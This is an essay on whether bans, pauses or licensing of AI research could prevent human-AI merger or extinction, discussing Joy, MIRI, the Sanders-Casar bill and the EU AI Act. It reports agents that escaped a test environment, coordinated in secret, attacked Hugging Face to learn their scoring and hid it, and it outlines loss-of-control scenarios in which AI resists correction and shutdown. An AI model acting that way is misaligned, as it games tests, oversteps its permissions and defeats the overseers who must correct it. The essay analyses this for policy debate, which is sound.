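# Could Laws on AI Research Prevent Human-AI Merger or Human Extinction?

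## What merger, extinction and regulation of research mean here

Laws on AI research forbid, delay or supervise work that would make AI more capable. Since 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy urged people to give up some kinds of knowledge altogether, writers have argued over whether such laws could prevent people from merging with machines, or prevent machines from wiping people out or replacing them. The argument is hard to follow at first, partly because "merger" has at least three meanings and "regulating research" has more.

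Human-level AI, which many researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), matches people across most kinds of thinking work. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all of it. Some writers set a higher bar. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) require AGI to equal the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, and they think a superintelligence might surpass people by as much as people surpass frogs. US officials now use "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind.

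### Three senses of merger

Human-AI merger is the joining of human minds with AI. The most literal version uses an implanted brain-computer interface, which links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. If the computer runs a capable AI model and the link is fast enough, a person with the implant might come to use the model's abilities as if they were their own. The person keeps a living body and brain, so humans would still exist after this kind of merger.

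Gradual replacement goes further. Surgeons would swap brain tissue for artificial parts, a little at a time, until no living tissue remained. Uploading aims at the same end in one step, with a machine scanning the brain in fine detail and a computer running a working copy. Nobody has done either to a person. Whether a human being would survive depends on what a human being is. If it is a living organism, it would not survive. If it is a set of memories, a character and a continuing train of thought, it perhaps would, although uploading complicates this because the original person might still be alive alongside the copy. If everyone uploaded, no living humans would remain, and observers could disagree about whether that was extinction or survival.

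In deep dependence, people hand over so much of their work and judgement to AI systems that they can no longer separate themselves from those systems without ruin. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for handling AGI, point out that this can happen while people still give all the orders. An AI that does a company's countless small tasks has power over the company even if it is never made chief executive. Human bodies and brains stay as they were, so human beings go on existing, but they may no longer be in charge.

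Some people have also proposed merger as a remedy, arguing that if humans used technology to keep pace with the machines, the machines could not gain too much power over them. Sotala and Yampolskiy listed merging, along with regulation, among the most promising medium-term responses to AGI. On that view, a law that prevented merger might remove a defence against extinction.

### Extinction and the routes to it

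Extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of all human beings. Extinction is a far narrower category than catastrophe, a word Sotala and Yampolskiy reserve for global harm that kills at least ten million people. A few writers deny that extinction would matter. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis has suggested that machines cleverer than people in every way would be better to have in the universe than people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replies that such machines might not be conscious and might not care about anything people value.

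The route to extinction that gets most attention is loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct or shut down the AI systems they have built. Developers build a system that pursues goals, but nobody has managed to write down everything people value, so the goals come out somewhat wrong. In an example from Sotala and Yampolskiy, a machine with the task of satisfying people's preferences might alter their brains so that they wanted only what was easy to supply. Nearly every goal is easier to reach if the system has more resources and nobody switches it off, so a capable system has reason to gather resources and resist correction whatever its goal is. If it becomes strong enough to succeed, people die as a side effect, as animals do when builders clear a forest without any hostility towards them.

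Critics dispute several of these steps. Blay Whitby sees no particular reason why AI systems would want to act against people. The physicist David Deutsch holds that human minds are already universal reasoners, which would rule out a superintelligence above them. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer that a system could be dangerous without being cleverer than people, because it could copy itself, coordinate closely with its copies and think faster. They seem right that such a system could be powerful, but this leaves open how badly its goals would go wrong. That is a question about alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend.

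Alignment does not protect against deliberate misuse. An AI that obeys its user makes it easier for that user to do something terrible, such as create a new biological weapon.

War between rival states is the next route to extinction. Rendall and colleagues describe how a race for superintelligence could start one, because each side fears that the other is about to gain a decisive lead. AI might find the submarines and mobile launchers that protect a nuclear arsenal from a first strike, and a government that expects to lose its arsenal has a reason to fire early. Governments with less time to decide are also tempted to automate their decisions, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" launch system. The political scientist James Fearon doubts the premise because he expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to beat. Rendall and colleagues themselves link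 the threat to human survival more to loss of control than to war. Misuse and war would cause extinction only if the weapons reached everyone, including people in very remote places, and most such disasters would probably stop short of that.

Slow displacement happens without any single disaster. Companies and governments replace people with AI because it is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes, and AI systems make more of the decisions each year until replacing the systems is impractical. Sotala and Yampolskiy borrow a comparison with Britain's working horses, which numbered 3.25 million in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. Horses could have stayed in work at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have covered their feed. Later writers call the human version gradual disempowerment. It begins the same way as merger by dependence, and the two differ only in whether people keep enough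 power or usefulness for anyone to go on supporting them.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is stored as a file of numbers called weights, and making it takes chips, data, methods and staff. The weights start out random. Thousands of chips then run the model over an enormous body of text and other data. At each step the model predicts what comes next, and a program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Training compute is the total arithmetic used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

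Chips are governments' strongest means of controlling AI research. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the power to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. A handful of factories make nearly all of the best chips, and a handful of suppliers provide the memory and the machines that print the circuits. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Inspectors can find these factories and data centres, but chips that have already been smuggled or that sit on military sites are much harder to trace.

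The other ingredients are less useful to regulators. Data can be copied at almost no cost. Methods spread through papers and the people who know them, and they improve quickly. Barnett cites estimates implying that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year, a range too wide to plan around with much confidence. Staff are a better prospect, because few researchers can advance the frontier and a government would struggle to gather them in secret. But interviews with researchers lose their value once AI systems do the research.

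A model is much harder for a government to control after it has been trained. A model that took a vast data centre to train can run on a few chips. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and no developer can prove to a rival state that it has deleted every copy. Barnett concludes that a government worried about a dangerous model should stop its training, because containing it later may be prohibitively difficult.

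The meaning of "research" is also less obvious than it sounds. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a series of jobs in the company's own laboratory: staff design an improvement, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, watch for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add the successful ideas to the main training run. A failure in any of these jobs can delay the rest. A law could regulate all of these jobs or only one, and some of them are ordinary software engineering.

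### The kinds of rule

A rule on research limits what people may investigate. Roman Yampolskiy has proposed review boards like those that oversee medical and social science research at universities, with powers ranging from supervision to prohibition. A rule on training limits how a particular model may be made. The usual proposal is a compute cap, a legal limit on the amount of computation used to train any one model. A rule on release applies after training. A government might require safety tests before the public gets access, or forbid developers to publish the weights. A rule on use restricts what hospitals, armies or banks may do with a model, rather than the model itself.

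People in this debate often use "AI research" to include training, with some reason. Barnett's plan forbids training above a threshold and also restricts research into doing more with less compute, because he expects the threshold to hold for only months without the research restrictions. An early rule restricts a good deal of harmless work, but waiting may mean the rule comes after the damage.

The effect of a rule also depends on how many kinds of model it covers. In August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted it to more secure computers. Within a week the chips allotted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but an increase in chips allotted to other models offset about 85% of that drop. This was one company over one week, but companies rarely leave expensive hardware idle, so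 a law that covered only one kind of model would very likely push work towards other kinds.

Rules differ in force as well as in target. A ban forbids the work indefinitely, although a legislature can repeal it. A pause halts frontier development until a stated condition is met. The Decoder reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so in a way that outsiders could check. Licensing allows certain work only with a government's approval. The American judge Richard Posner suggested a version of this for dangerous science in general, in which a federal board would review projects and forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival. Liability allows the work but makes the developer pay for any harm afterwards. It can discourage carelessness over ordinary accidents, but it is weak against extinction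 because no one would be left to bring a claim.

In practice the categories overlap. A pause is effectively a ban if nobody knows how to meet the condition for lifting it, and so is a licensing requirement if the licensing office refuses every applicant.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

Most researchers do not think human-level AI has arrived, though Rendall and colleagues note that a few do. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and forecasts have since moved much earlier. In October OpenAI released a collection of new mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal versions of the proofs.

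The more important development for laws on research is that AI now does part of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November sequel to the September account, covers the company's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. In October they completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers also changed what they delegated over those months, so some of the gain may come from a better choice of tasks. The agents' abilities are uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they failed 75% of the complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models.

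Anthropic instead measures how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, the company estimates that this share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by how long they would take a person. It relies partly on Claude's own ratings, which is a reason for some caution.

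If people still do a share *h* of the work and AI does the rest instantly, the work can go at most 1/*h* times as fast. That limit is about 1.35 times when *h* is 74%, 2 times at 50% and 100 times at 1%. Sotala and Yampolskiy used the same reasoning in 2015 to warn that early automation could give a false sense of safety, because most of the acceleration comes at the end. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, estimates that Anthropic's models now improve on benchmarks of well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and finds that AI assistance likely caused most of the increase. The 1.9 estimate is above the 1.35 limit, presumably because Claude also helps with work it does not lead. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and gains on well-specified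 tasks may not carry over to vaguer ones.

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with little human help, has not happened. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubts that it will produce the runaway growth many in the field expect. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported in September that OpenAI's chief scientist is worried enough to want a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

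### Four views and four disputed questions

Four views dominate the debate over what the law should do. Some people want to ban superintelligence because they think no one could control it. Others want to license and supervise the research, keeping its benefits while watching for danger. Others would leave research free because they think restrictions would do more harm than they prevent or give power to the wrong people. And some want people to merge with AI so that it doesn't leave them behind. Much of their disagreement is about facts and predictions: whether limits on AI research would apply to a merger at all, whether anyone can check that developers and states obey the limits, whether rival states would keep to them, and whether the time gained would lower the risk of extinction.

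## The case for banning superintelligence

### Joy and relinquishment

In the autumn of 1998, Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, was talking with the philosopher John Searle in a hotel bar when the inventor Ray Kurzweil joined them. Kurzweil said that technology would improve faster and faster, and that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle replied that this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of such talk as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil, and he grew more uneasy after reading part of Kurzweil's forthcoming book, which described humans gaining near immortality by becoming one with their machines. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000, explains why.

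Joy feared that robots would replace people. The roboticist Hans Moravec had compared robots to the northern mammals that crossed into South America when the Panama isthmus rose and eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford them. Joy also quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. In it, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until switching the machines off would be suicidal. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane and was disturbed to find some merit in his reasoning.

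Joy also worried about humans merging with robots. His friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, told him that the change would come gradually and people would get used to it, but Joy doubted that people who downloaded themselves into machines would still be themselves, or even human. He saw merger as another way to lose humanity rather than a defence against the machines.

Joy wrote about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things from individual atoms and molecules), and he thought all three were harder to contain than nuclear weapons. A bomb programme needs rare materials, closely guarded information and, usually, large facilities. The newer technologies would need only knowledge, which anyone can copy. Unlike bombs, their products could also copy themselves. Companies were developing these technologies for profit, so governments could not confine the work to national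 laboratories, as the United States had done with the atomic bomb at Los Alamos.

He was partly wrong about AI. Frontier models need scarce chips, so AI does have something like uranium, and most modern plans for enforcing a ban depend on that bottleneck. But he was right about the commercial pressure and about how easy a finished product would be to copy. If developers keep finding ways to train models with less compute, his picture of small groups armed with dangerous knowledge could still come true.

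His remedy was relinquishment, or choosing not to pursue certain kinds of knowledge. He had considered leaving Earth, which would abandon most people, and building defensive shields, which he thought would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against. His main precedent was the unconditional American decision to stop developing biological weapons and the 1972 international convention that followed. The United States had reasoned that such weapons would take enormous effort to create but that others could then copy them easily.

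The precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the convention but ran a large secret weapons programme, and biological weapons never had paying customers as AI does. Joy expected that checking compliance would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy and trade secrecy. He also left open exactly which research should stop. Kurzweil answered that giving up whole fields would sacrifice too much and drive the work underground.

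### The argument in its modern form

Recent advocates of a ban want people to give up much less, only superintelligence and the work that leads directly to it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is among the most persistent of them.

1. Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, or how to check whether one is aligned.
2. The first serious failure would be final, because a misaligned superintelligence would stop people from correcting it and would probably kill them all.
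3. So nobody should build one until researchers can show that it would be safe.

Barnett and Scher (2025) defend all of this in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, writing for MIRI's technical governance team but not for the whole institute. They argue that researchers cannot properly inspect the motives of today's AI systems and do not know how to do so even in principle. They think robust alignment may take decades of work, while companies could build AI in the 2020s that is capable of causing a catastrophe.

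The case for a ban depends most on the claim that failure would be final, because a ban makes sense only if a failure might leave nobody to learn from it. People have often built things before they understood them. Engineers studied the wreckage of early aircraft, and later aircraft crashed less. If AI failures stay small enough to survive, developers can learn in the same way, and ignorance about alignment is a reason for testing and supervision rather than a ban.

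An AI system too weak to overpower people does best by cooperating with them, whatever its goals are, so good behaviour from weak systems is poor evidence about strong ones. The first real test would involve a system that could overpower people. Sceptics can answer that abilities may grow gradually, in which case a partly capable system would probably try, fail, and give everyone a warning. No safe experiment can settle this, but supporters of a ban do not need certainty. If there is even a one in ten chance that the first failure would kill everyone, the benefits would have to be extraordinary to justify going ahead, and the remaining questions are what people would give up under a ban and whether it would work.

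Supporters of a ban now cite a break-in at Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment that should have been isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents were looking for answers to their assignment, tried to hide their cheating, and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their human supervisors. METR describes the motive slightly differently, saying that the agents mainly seemed to want to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

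The break-in is strong evidence that a leading company could not contain its own agents, and that agents can coordinate and conceal things without permission. It is much weaker evidence that such a failure would be irreversible. The agents were pursuing a test score, people found out, and investigators published an account the next month. A supporter of licensing could describe the break-in as an accident that people learned from. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, draws a harsher lesson. He runs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, and thinks AI companies have already lost control of their products.

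### What the alternatives to a halt look like

A ban could be a bad policy and still be better than every alternative, so Barnett and Scher compare four courses the world might take.

In the scenario they prefer, states first build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work anywhere. The states then use it to halt frontier development, possibly for decades, until researchers have good reason to believe that work can resume safely. In a US national project, the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to take control of AI development worldwide. Under a light touch, companies continue with little interference, much as they did in 2025. Under a threat of sabotage, great powers deter each other by threatening to wreck any project that gets too far ahead.

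| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

*Risk ratings by Barnett and Scher.*

Barnett and Scher object to a national project because too many things would have to go right. The United States would have to keep its lead, keep the technology away from terrorists, avoid a war with rivals who saw superintelligence coming, and align it in a hurry. They think the last of these would be close to miraculous. Even if all of this went right, the people in charge of the project might use the superintelligence to seize power.

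Barnett and Scher also consider the light-touch approach extremely unsafe. Companies are racing one another and cannot yet protect their models from state spies, so whatever they build will spread. Some people would accept that spread and invest heavily in defensive technology. Barnett and Scher doubt this would be enough, since biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against.

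Sabotage might slow everyone down without a treaty, but only while each state can see what its rivals are doing and disrupt them before they gain a decisive advantage. It also requires security that stops terrorists but that foreign governments can still get through.

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgement, and they are somewhat too favourable to the halt because the two researchers rate one that the world has already joined and enforces collectively. They list the difficulty of getting there separately, as a drawback. If a major state refused to join and the others tried to force it to, the risk of war would not be low. Barnett and Scher also acknowledge that a halt would delay the benefits of AI, that governments could abuse the powers it gave them, and that the plan leaves open how development would eventually restart.

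They also concede that there was too little political will for a halt in 2025. For now, they ask only that the Off Switch be built, leaving the decision to use it for later. This is easier to defend, since even people who expect alignment to go well might want a way to stop a terrorist's AI project. MIRI staff have since drafted a treaty for the purpose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI.

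### Who supports a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists among the signatories the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, also signed, as did the businessman Richard Branson and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The list is good evidence that the coalition is wide, but only the researchers' names count for much as evidence about the danger.

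The demand as worded is milder than the headlines suggest. A prohibition that ends when scientists agree is strictly speaking a pause, though it applies only to superintelligence and could last a very long time. Barnett and Scher's proposed halt is also conditional. Few people who say they want a ban have asked for a permanent one.

Other supporters would stop more than superintelligence. In September 2026, over 60 civil society organisations and experts called for a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. On its face, that would stop new frontier models well below superhuman level. That same month Aguirre, who heads the organisation behind the best-known call for a ban, wanted to halt only the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement. He also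 wanted most of the tools of licensing, including government licences before both development and release, and criminal liability for executives in cases of significant harm.

Some support for a ban comes from inside AI companies. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes two employees who back an American bill to ban superintelligence. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly, and that nobody should gamble on the result. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking personally, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the current path. These are the views of two individuals, and their employers are still building frontier models.

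The campaign extends beyond the United States. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported on a similar effort in Britain and on plans by the campaign group ControlAI to work with legislators in other countries.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The American bill comes from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. They announced it on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the text on 23 September, the week of Chinese president Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Sanders's office presented it in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control.

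#### What counts as superintelligence

The central clause permanently forbids anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. A system can qualify through its performance or through its power.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from the day of the announcement, sets a performance test that covers any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and any AI that someone could easily modify to do so. The later text seems narrower. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system now has to beat human performance in most domains or tasks.

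Either version sets a threshold far below what most writers mean by superintelligence, and the models of late 2026 may already be close to it. Whether they meet it depends largely on which humans and which tasks a court would choose for the comparison. OpenAI's agents still fail at most of the delegated research tasks that would take a person between two and eight hours, so they clearly fall short of the company's researchers. But most adults could not do any of those tasks, so a court that compared the agents with ordinary adults could find that they exceed human performance at AI research, mathematics and programming. Under the wording of 3 September, current frontier models probably qualify. Under the later wording, they probably do not if the comparison is with competent professionals, but a prosecutor would have an arguable case.

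Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, so the sponsors presumably do not mean to outlaw products already on sale. Because the bill carries prison sentences, it should make that explicit.

Under the power test, a system counts as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This test is much closer to what supporters of a ban fear, but it is very hard to apply. Only the disaster itself would prove conclusively that a system had this power, so regulators would have to infer the danger from lesser abilities.

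#### Precursor abilities

The bill calls some of these lesser abilities "precursor characteristics" of superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives three examples: an AI deceiving humans, modifying its own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Accounts differ on what would happen if a model had a dangerous ability. Roll Call describes a ban on such systems, and Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes Sanders's office describing a similar ban on systems that can subvert shutdown commands. According to the sponsors' own summary, a new federal agency would instead supervise the removal of dangerous abilities.

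A flat ban on AI that can deceive people would cover models that already exist, since OpenAI's agents were trying to hide their conduct in July. Requiring developers to remove the ability to deceive sounds gentler, but it assumes that they know how. If nobody can reliably align an AI system, it is doubtful that anybody can reliably remove its ability to deceive.

#### The pause and the new department

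A separate clause would pause work on advanced AI, which the sponsors define as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach that threshold in less than twelve days at full speed. Frontier developers use at least that many chips, so the pause would cover nearly all of their new models.

The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies could meet those rules with alignment still unsolved. Barnett and Scher, by contrast, would keep their halt in place until researchers had solved the technical problems. Opponents of the department in Congress could also prolong the pause by refusing to fund the department.

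The department would have cabinet rank and a board of scientific advisers. Companies would need a charter from it to build or sell advanced AI. They would submit their plans before development and obtain final approval before public release, so the bill is a licensing law for AI below the level of superintelligence. The department would also monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The destruction provision assumes that people could still destroy one.

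#### Penalties and agreements abroad

People who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The penalties would also apply to attempts, so prosecutors could act before anyone came to harm, which ordinary liability does not allow.

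Finally, the bill would commit the United States to seeking a global ban through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. The new department would work on this with the State Department. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory pause at home without an agreement abroad, but the bill would require the pause even without one. Barnett and Scher insist that a halt has to be global, so by their standard an American ban could only be a first step.

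#### Its reception

The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and Fortune reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. That same week, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, had criticized the proposal as soon as Sanders and Casar announced it. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that banning advances in AI would be a profound mistake because more capable systems could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026).

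Even some AI safety campaigners had reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

### Whether anyone can draw the line

Opponents of a ban argue more generally that no precise threshold separates advanced AGI from superintelligence, so a ban would be difficult to define and enforce, according to the Wikipedia article *Superintelligence ban*. A vague threshold would leave honest companies unsure what is legal and let dishonest ones claim they are complying.

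The best reply is that the law can forbid something measurable instead. Legislators set speed limits this way, since nobody can say exactly how fast is too fast on a given road. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on developing any AI system above an agreed amount of compute. A company knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, so it can tell whether the run would be legal. Sanders and Casar use a numerical limit like this for their pause, but not for their permanent ban, where the penalties are heaviest and precision would help most.

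Compute is only a stand-in for danger, and it becomes a worse one as training gets more efficient. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^25 operations to train today. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, the slow end of the estimates Barnett cites, the same ability will take about 10^24 operations in two years. At the fast end, sixtyfold, it will take about 3 × 10^21. A fixed cap set to prevent that ability would soon allow developers to train it. Legislators would have to keep lowering the cap, or also restrict research into more efficient training, as Barnett proposes.

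A cap on training also doesn't limit how many copies of a model people run afterwards. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents working together, and their number was part of what made it serious.

A ban could also define superintelligence by several abilities at once. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would set up a federal programme to assess advanced AI. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the programme would look for systems that can operate on their own for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify themselves to escape human control. A ban on systems with all these abilities would not cover a program that excelled only at mathematics. But each added condition would give developers another way to stay just outside the definition, and regulators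 would still have to judge abilities that show up fully only after training.

So a ban probably needs a numerical limit, and legislators would have to set it with a wide safety margin because nobody knows where the danger starts. That seems workable, but the ban would also forbid many systems that are nowhere near superintelligence, including some of the medical and scientific ones that Castro wants to keep.

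## The case for licensing and supervising AI research

Supporters of licensing would have officials judge each project individually, to avoid forbidding harmless systems along with dangerous ones. A developer would apply before a large training run and describe the model and its safeguards. The regulator could approve the run, attach conditions or refuse. It could also give permission in stages, as drug regulators do when they let a company try a medicine on a few dozen volunteers before giving it to thousands of patients. A developer might train a model to an agreed size, hand it over for tests, and train it further only if it passed.

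On this view, licensing and supervision let people keep most of the benefits of AI and still stop a project that looks dangerous. Regulators can also tighten or relax their conditions as they learn more, which is harder with a prohibition written into a statute.

### Hughes's reply to Joy

Hughes (2007) made an early version of this case in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, a response to Bill Joy. He shares Joy's fears about engineered plagues, self-copying nanomachines and machines with wills of their own. He argues that even if each is unlikely, the possible loss is large enough to justify dramatic action. But he rejects relinquishment, because moratoria "cannot and will not be implemented".

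Hughes takes his evidence from arms control. After the Second World War many scientists and peace activists wanted every state to give up nuclear weapons, but the nuclear powers refused. People also wanted the electricity that reactors produced. So in 1957 the United Nations created the International Atomic Energy Agency to keep nuclear power safe, and the agency later began investigating states that might be using power stations as cover for a weapons programme. Hughes calls the progress slight, but he thinks agencies like this one have achieved all of it. He expects the same of AI, since it too has uses that nobody wants to give up.

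Hughes also thinks that giving up a technology would leave people defenceless against states that cheat, as the Soviet Union did over biological weapons. He credits American biomedical research with giving the country some means to respond to such weapons. A complete ban on work with smallpox or anthrax would also have stopped research into vaccines and detectors. He suggests that over several decades, renouncing technology might be riskier than developing it, because people would face natural dangers such as new diseases and asteroids without better tools.

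Hughes regards voluntary codes and national rules as ways to buy time. He wants international agencies with the power to inspect laboratories in any country, backed by penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. Laboratories would track materials, vet their staff and submit some research for review before publication. Governments would fund defensive technology, partly by taxing companies that profit from dangerous technology, because private investors see little profit in preventing a hypothetical apocalypse. All of this would have to be in place before the threat emerged. Even Ray Kurzweil, Joy's optimistic opponent, accepted a small part of the idea. In 2005 he and Joy jointly condemned the online publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome and called for international agreements to limit such publications.

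Much of Hughes's objection to bans also applies to his own plan. He records that neither the United States nor Russia would accept inspections of nuclear sites at any time and place, and that plans for inspecting biological laboratories failed in 2001, when the Bush administration withdrew. (Hughes writes that it left the biological weapons convention, but the United States is still a member.) A government that will not give up dangerous research is unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors backed by sanctions. Hughes admits that his agencies may sound as unrealistic as relinquishment. Still, states have more reason to join a scheme that lets them keep the useful parts of a technology than to accept a ban, and most have joined the atomic energy agency.

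He was too pessimistic about inspecting AI research in particular. He thought the concept of a "facility" was irrelevant to it, so monitoring would have to cover the whole internet. But training frontier models turned out to require huge data centres, which inspectors can at least find and visit.

### Other proposals for regulating research

Sotala and Yampolskiy reviewed Hughes's idea in 2015 along with many others. The most detailed plan they found was Grant Wilson's proposal for a treaty. A panel of experts would decide whether a line of research raised a "reasonable level of concern". If it did, every member state would have to regulate or temporarily prohibit that research. The treaty would also provide for ethical oversight of researchers and a check on scientific publications. Unlike a compute cap, this kind of trigger does not go out of date when training becomes more efficient. But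 it depends on the experts agreeing, and AI researchers disagree sharply about the danger.

John McGinnis argued that the government should fund research into safe AGI and not try to regulate other AI research. Shane Legg suggested funding it as a venture capitalist would, backing promising teams and dropping those that made no progress. Grants meet less resistance than inspections, but they don't restrict anyone's research, and a company in a hurry can ignore the safety researchers' findings.

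Review boards and grants could both serve what Nick Bostrom called differential technological progress, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect people from them. But it can be hard to tell the two kinds apart. Better computer networks might give a hostile AI more machines to seize, or they might be harder to attack. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt even argued for investing in AGI early, while hardware was still primitive enough to keep progress slow.

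The survey also covers mass surveillance that could catch secret projects. Carl Shulman proposed machine inspectors that would have unlimited access to a state's secrets but could communicate only about treaty violations. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that voters would accept mass surveillance for the sake of AI alone. They also point out that rules need support among the people they bind, since developers who think the danger is exaggerated can comply with a rule's wording and still defeat its purpose.

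Despite all this, they favour regulation. They point out that states have brought many other technologies under international rules, and they think an arms race for AGI would be one of the worst possible outcomes. They support trying regulation without endorsing a particular scheme, because the most effective form "remains unclear".

Goertzel and Pitt did not expect regulation soon. They thought it might take an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made AGI look possible to politicians and the public, and warned that developers might then build AGI before diplomats finished a treaty. American federal policy in 2026 has roughly followed this pattern, with the government making rules in a hurry after models had become good at hacking.

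### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the most developed law of this kind. It covers providers of general-purpose models and puts extra duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". These risks include loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, the same figure that the Sanders-Casar bill uses for its pause. The European Commission can also designate smaller models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it, which can be before training ends. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

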